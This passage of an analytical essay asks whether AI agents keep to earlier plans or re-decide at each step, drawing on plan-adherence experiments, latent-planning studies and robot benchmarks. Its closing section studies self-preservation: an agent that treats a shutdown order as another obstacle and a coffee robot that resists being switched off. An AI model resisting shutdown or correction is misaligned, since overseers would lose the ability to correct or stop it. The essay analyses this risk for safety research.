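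People usually intend their long projects in both senses, but they can be engaged in a project without having settled whether to finish it. The frictionless deliberator is engaged in assembling the wardrobe even if she treats whether to finish it as an open question at every step. Ferrero's argument therefore supports the claim that long activities need intentions only if "intention" means engagement, and in that sense the claim is close to a definition of a long activity.

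Re-deliberation that takes little effort undermines only the practice of settling questions in advance. It makes engagement in an activity easier, but engagement doesn't protect a decision from being reopened. If a woman who has spent all morning fully engaged in assembling a wardrobe learns over lunch that it won't fit through the bedroom door, she can stop at once. If nothing changes, she will choose to continue each time she reconsiders, and philosophers dispute whether reliably making the same choice amounts to intending to continue.

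## Predicting an AI system from its past decisions or from its present situation

We can predict whether the wardrobe will be finished without settling that dispute. The prediction depends on what influences the agent's next choice. If its earlier decisions do, they are the best guide to what it will do, but if it works everything out afresh, the best guide is its goals and the situation it will be in.

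### Two forecasts

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a slow program and decides to rewrite the part that reads files. Halfway through, it finds a library that would do the job slightly better. Finishing the rewrite is now worth 50 and switching to the library is worth 52, after allowing for the work that switching would waste. An observer who forecasts from the agent's decision expects it to finish the rewrite, while one who forecasts from its goal and situation expects it to switch.

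Both observers would have predicted the rewrite if the library had been worth 45, and a switch to it if it had been worth 80. Their forecasts differ only when the alternative is better, but not by enough to make a committed agent reopen its decision.

Most of what an agent does is therefore poor evidence of which forecast to trust. Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be committed or to decide afresh. Faced with the library, a committed agent would finish the rewrite 90% of the time, and one that decides afresh would finish it 20% of the time. If the agent finishes the rewrite, the chance that it is committed rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%. If the observer instead sees a hundred ordinary steps that both kinds of agent would have taken, the chance stays at 50%.

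An observer who forecasts from a past decision also needs different knowledge, namely what the agent decided and how firmly it keeps to its decisions, rather than what it wants, what it believes and what it will encounter. Forecasting from the situation can be difficult even in a simulation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested a program that inferred a simulated agent's beliefs and desires from the first half of its path. The researchers then edited these beliefs or desires and had the program predict the agent's new goal. In 6% to 22% of cases, the program's first guess matched the goal the simulated agent would have chosen, and in 33% to 47%, its top five guesses included that goal.

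An observer who has a language model and its current context can run the model to see what it does next. But this shows only the next step, and the observer still has to guess what the model will find later.

### Persistence without a stored decision

*Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of a robot that reaches a door it can't open. People would expect it to find another way to its goal, perhaps by making a tool or asking someone for help. A robot with no record of its past decisions can also do this, and look determined to an observer, as long as its goal stays the same. If its goal is to deliver a parcel, for example, it can work out at the closed door what would now get the parcel delivered, and try another door.

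Such an agent may even be more persistent than one that relies on a stored decision. Suppose an agent decides afresh at each step, with a 99% chance of choosing an action that serves its goal. Over 100 steps, it strays once on average, and it usually returns to its goal at the next step. Another agent follows a stored decision but has a 1% chance at each step of losing it for good. Over the same 100 steps, it stays on course for 63 on average and has a 37% chance of still pursuing its goal at the end.

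*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) lists goal persistence among its criteria for a lasting identity, and criticises language models because they "treat each turn as a fresh local optimization problem". They derive their objectives anew from each prompt, so a model may give up accuracy to be agreeable when a user asserts something false. This weakness arises because the prompt has changed, not because the model stores no decision.

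A system may be a capable agent without having a plan. Even if it has written one, that doesn't show it is committed to the plan.

### Do agents follow their plans?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested agents running on three open models. Each agent wrote a plan for its task, then worked one action at a time with the plan in its context. The researchers counted a run as keeping to the plan only if the agent carried out every step their program could check, in the declared order. The agent could take other actions between those steps. The table gives the share of runs that kept to the plan for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B.

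| Task | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| Fixing software | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |

Across the three models, the overall figures ranged from 12% for software to 68% for WebArena.

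A longer plan gives an agent more chances to skip something. If an agent had a 77% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete about 31%, 18% and 10% of plans in the three length groups, which is close to the Mind2Web figures. The decline is much steeper on household chores, so longer plans there must have had some further disadvantage.

The measure is also rough. When two people judged whether 100 of the household runs had kept to their plans, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

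Having the plan in its context did little to raise the model's success rate either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the household chores without a plan and 48% with one. It completed 56% when the surrounding program made it follow a fixed plan, and 84% when the program split the task into subgoals and assigned them to separate workers. When a program enforces the plan, an observer can read the plan to predict the order in which the system will attempt things, whether or not the model itself is committed to anything.

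*From Plan to Action*, by Shuyang Liu, Saman Dehghan and colleagues, examined plans that developers had written for coding agents. In the standard plan, the agent finds the relevant code, reproduces the bug, patches it and checks the patch. When the researchers deleted the plan, Devstral-small, a coding model, mostly went through the same four phases anyway. Two DeepSeek models tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it.

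When the plan told agents to patch the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small usually reproduced it first. It scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale for following the prescribed order, compared with at least 0.97 when the plan had the usual order and the program repeated it every five steps. Knowing the habits this agent learned in training helps more in predicting it than reading its instructions does. Such a habit can make an agent very predictable even if the agent hasn't decided anything.

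### Changing the plan and nothing else

These experiments changed the plan at the start of a task, so the agents were soon in different situations. To find out whether an earlier plan influences a choice directly, an experimenter has to hold the situation fixed.

Chen and colleagues represent an agent's next action as a random draw from its policy:

aₖ ~ π(· | g, hₖ, mₖ),

where g is the goal, hₖ the history of the interaction and mₖ the agent's memory. A plan can enter through the history or the memory. The experimenter stops the agent at a chosen moment, keeps its goal, its files and the rest of its context as they are, and runs the next step many times with the original plan and many times with the plan edited or deleted. The difference between the two sets of actions is

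D = ½ Σ |P(a | s, plan) − P(a | s, no plan)|,

where s is everything the experimenter holds fixed and the sum is over the possible actions a. If the plan makes no difference, D is 0. If the agent never takes the same action with the plan as without it, D is 1.

Suppose the agent from the first example has just found the library. In 100 runs with its plan, it continues the rewrite 80 times, installs the library 15 times and does something else 5 times. In 100 runs without the plan, the figures are 30, 65 and 5. Then

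D = ½ (0.50 + 0.50 + 0) = 0.5.

Some difference would appear by chance even under identical conditions. If an agent were equally likely to choose either of two actions, two sets of 100 runs would differ by about 0.06 on average. The experimenter should therefore compare D with the difference between two sets of runs that both include the plan.

The experimenter should choose a moment when the rewrite is not clearly the best option. Otherwise, even a committed agent will continue it with or without the plan, and D will be close to 0. The experimenter must leave the half-finished rewrite in place, because it affects the value of finishing, but must also remove any messages in which the agent mentions its plan, or the agent could recover the plan from them.

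*Project Ariadne* (2026) uses a similar method to check whether an agent's stated reasoning affects its answer. It replaces one step with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from there. It compares final answers, whereas a test for commitment should compare next actions, before the runs reach different situations.

### Whose plan is it?

A large D doesn't show that the agent is committed. It may have written the plan after reading files no longer in its context, so the plan gives it information about the task. An agent that decides everything afresh should use that information too. The experimenter can allow for this by adding a condition in which the agent sees the same plan presented as another agent's suggestion.

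| What the agent sees | Continues the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Its own plan | 80% |
| The same plan, as another agent's suggestion | 55% |
| No plan | 30% |

With these invented figures, 25 of the 50 points come from the information in the plan, and the other 25 come from the plan being the agent's own. The experimenter should describe the other agent as a copy of the same model that has read the same files. Otherwise the agent could have good reason to trust its own plan more.

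Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues made this comparison with answers instead of plans in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, often adding advice from an invented second model, with Gemma's first answer either visible or hidden by a placeholder. In a separate experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

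| Source of the first answer, as the model was told | Answer visible | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, but seeing the same kind of answer from another model made no significant difference. If the model had been responding to information, we would expect the other model's answer to have had the larger effect, because it was independent evidence, while the model's own answer added little that it couldn't work out again.

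When Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying what it was shown. This is a little like Bratman's exception for obvious cases, in that the earlier choice counted for much less when it was plainly mistaken.

When the adviser disagreed, though, the model changed its answer 39% of the time if the answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. With the answer hidden, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy warranted, while with the answer visible it remained slightly overconfident. So to predict the model's final answer, an observer would need to know both its first answer and whether anyone was going to challenge it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, but all these models are old, and agents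 may treat a plan for a long task differently from an answer to a quiz question.

### Plans inside the model

A model may also represent later steps internally without writing them down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if the representation causes the model to produce a particular later word and shapes the words that lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features that represented the coming noun, the correct "an" became less likely. When they amplified those features fivefold in cases a model had got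 wrong, "an" became more likely.

The models planned less when they completed rhyming couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models represented the rhyme in advance but mostly didn't choose earlier words to lead up to it. Larger models planned more, so these results may underestimate how much today's best models plan. Earlier research had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku constructed a line to lead up to its rhyme.

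*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. It also found that the model's predictions rely most on recent computation, and that the model keeps some information about correct continuations it didn't choose.

Being able to read a later word from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the information a model contains from the information that affects its output, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a representation of a later word to influence whether the model produces that word. This requirement tests whether a model looks ahead, but it doesn't establish commitment, because a model that looks ahead can still switch words as soon as a slightly better one becomes available. To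 test for commitment, a researcher would have to make a better continuation available after the representation had formed and see whether the model still produced the original word.

### Interrupting a robot

With some robots, an experimenter can delete a stored plan without changing anything else, because the plan is a queue of movements. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, deleted stored plans in this way as part of a benchmark in which something changes midway through a task. A simulated robot arm receives five instructions in a row, and the benchmark runs each case three times. The runs are identical until the affected instruction begins. In one run nothing changes, in another the change is present from the start of that instruction, and in the third it happens while the arm is moving.

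If a robot were committed to an outdated plan, it should succeed less often when the change came mid-motion than when it was there from the start. The table compares the two success rates, averaged over ten robot policies.

| What changed | Effect of arriving mid-motion, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees, such as lighting or camera noise | +5.4 | +4.3 to +6.4 |
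| The position of objects or of the robot | −0.6 | −2.2 to +0.9 |
| The instruction | −9.4 | −16.4 to −3.6 |

Being already in motion helped the robot when the change affected what it saw. When Pakdamansavoji moved the arm back to where it had been when the instruction began, and rewound the policy's memory to the same moment, all ten policies did worse, by 3 to 20 points. Part of the difference came from the rewound robots having less time, but a robot already close to the block also has less left to do with a poor view.

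When Pakdamansavoji discarded only the queued movements, the result depended on the policy. X-VLA, which carries out 20 movements before its next observation, lost 4.7 points of its 6.2-point advantage over the rewound run, while three other policies kept most of theirs. Four policies have no queue because they decide again at every step, but they also did 4.0 to 8.1 points better than when rewound. For most of these policies, then, an observer would learn more from the arm's position and the policy's memory than from the queued movements.

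After the target block moved, the robots rarely kept reaching for its old position. Only 27 of 150 failed attempts passed through it.

Only the result for new instructions looks like commitment to an old goal. However, it comes from 230 exploratory cases and was not significant for any single policy. A robot that gets a new instruction midway may also be in the wrong place and have less time left, which would lower its success even if it dropped the old goal at once.

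### Intending an outcome without a plan

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without requiring a stored plan. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would be just as happy not to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

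Suppose a robot values its owner having coffee at 10 and the effort of fetching it at −2, so fetching it is worth 8 and staying put is worth 0. If the coffee were certain to arrive anyway, staying put would be worth 10, which is more than 8, so the robot intends the coffee. Fetching it also wears out the carpet, but the robot doesn't intend the wear, because staying put would still be worth 0 if the carpet were certain to wear out anyway. The robot does intend the means, such as getting the beans and working the espresso machine, because it could skip any of these that was certain to happen without it.

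Ward and colleagues add two refinements for harder cases. The first applies when, for example, someone gives to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, but no single reason would be enough. Ward and colleagues find the smallest set of outcomes that would make not giving just as good if they happened anyway, and count every outcome in that set as intended. The second refinement excludes luck. If a spy signals a submarine towards a minefield, but the signal fails and the submarine goes there by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to go there.

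Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not intention for the future. Their formal definition covers a single decision, though this can be the choice of a whole policy. On a planning account, intentions last. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, treats an intention as a commitment that persists across steps, with a target, a priority and conditions for continuing and ending. The commitment can remain inactive until the situation calls for it.

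| Agent | By Ward and colleagues' definition | On a planning account |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller who has decided to fly on Sunday but hasn't yet done anything about it | No intention, because there is no action to explain | Intends to fly |
| A robot that works out afresh at each step how to get the coffee | Intends the coffee and the means to it | No intention, unless an earlier choice influences later ones |
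| An agent that writes a plan and then ignores it | Intends only the outcomes for which it acts | Has a plan on paper but no intention to follow it |
| An agent that finishes its rewrite despite a slightly better library | Intends a faster program | Intends the rewrite, if its earlier decision is what keeps it going |

The accounts support different predictions. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that the robot should stop if someone else is sure to bring the coffee. On a planning account, an agent with an intention should not stop just because a slightly better option turns up.

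*Towards Responsible AI* attributes commitment to an agent if a score for its intention to reach a goal stays high from some point on and drops only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't. But an agent that decides afresh at every step would also score highly as long as its goal and its reasons stayed the same. The score measures persistence, so an observer would still have to vary the plan to find out whether the agent is keeping to an earlier decision or repeatedly reaching the same one.

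### What training for long tasks may produce

Developers increasingly train agents on tasks that take many steps. Such training could make agents keep to their decisions even if it doesn't penalize computation, because finishing a task earns a reward and switching makes finishing less likely. Suppose an agent has two equally good projects, each of which takes ten steps, and switching loses all progress. If it switches with probability 0.5 before each step after the first, it finishes its first project without switching only 0.2% of the time. If it switches with probability 0.05, it does so 63% of the time. Training that rewards finished projects would favour the agent that rarely switches, however quickly both agents think.

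Some indirect evidence supports this. Harb and colleagues found that a penalty for choosing again usually raised an agent's scores in games that paused while it computed. The agent in *Learning When to Plan* completed slightly more of its plans after reinforcement learning, though it also replaced more of them for good reason. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a game-playing agent with no built-in planning procedure. When the researchers changed what its memory represented, the agent formed worse plans and carried them out, so training had given it internal plans that affected what it did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on language models to plan than ordinary training does. In ordinary training the model always continues from the correct text, but in reinforcement learning it often has to continue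 from its own mistakes.

But none of this shows that the agents became committed in Bratman's sense. Training might have improved their estimates, so that they rarely saw a reason to switch. During training, an agent with better estimates could behave almost identically to one with a bias towards its current course. They would differ later, when a slightly better option appeared and the experimenter varied the plan. The result also depends on the tasks, because an agent that often had to abandon its course to earn the reward during training would learn to do that too.

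These distinctions matter for safety because people sometimes infer how dangerous an agent is from how persistent it is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that an agent has to overcome setbacks to be useful on long projects, but that one which overcomes *every* setback will treat a shut-down order as another obstacle. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the agent having a stored plan. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. A robot could reach that conclusion afresh at every step, so starting each turn without commitments doesn't make an AI system safe.

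Persistence alone does not show that an agent will resist correction. A coding agent may work on one problem for days only because the same instruction is in its context at every step, and it may change direction as soon as someone edits that instruction. Whether it would try to prevent the edit depends on its goal and on how certain it is of that goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in arguing that a system has less reason to resist correction if it is unsure that it has understood its goal.

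The reason an agent persists also determines what will stop it. If it derives each step from its current instructions, changing the instructions should be enough. If its earlier decisions still influence what it does, the people in charge may also have to remove its old plan or tell it that the plan no longer applies. A developer could find out which is needed by correcting the agent halfway through a task, leaving its plan in context in some runs and removing it in others, and comparing how often it complies.
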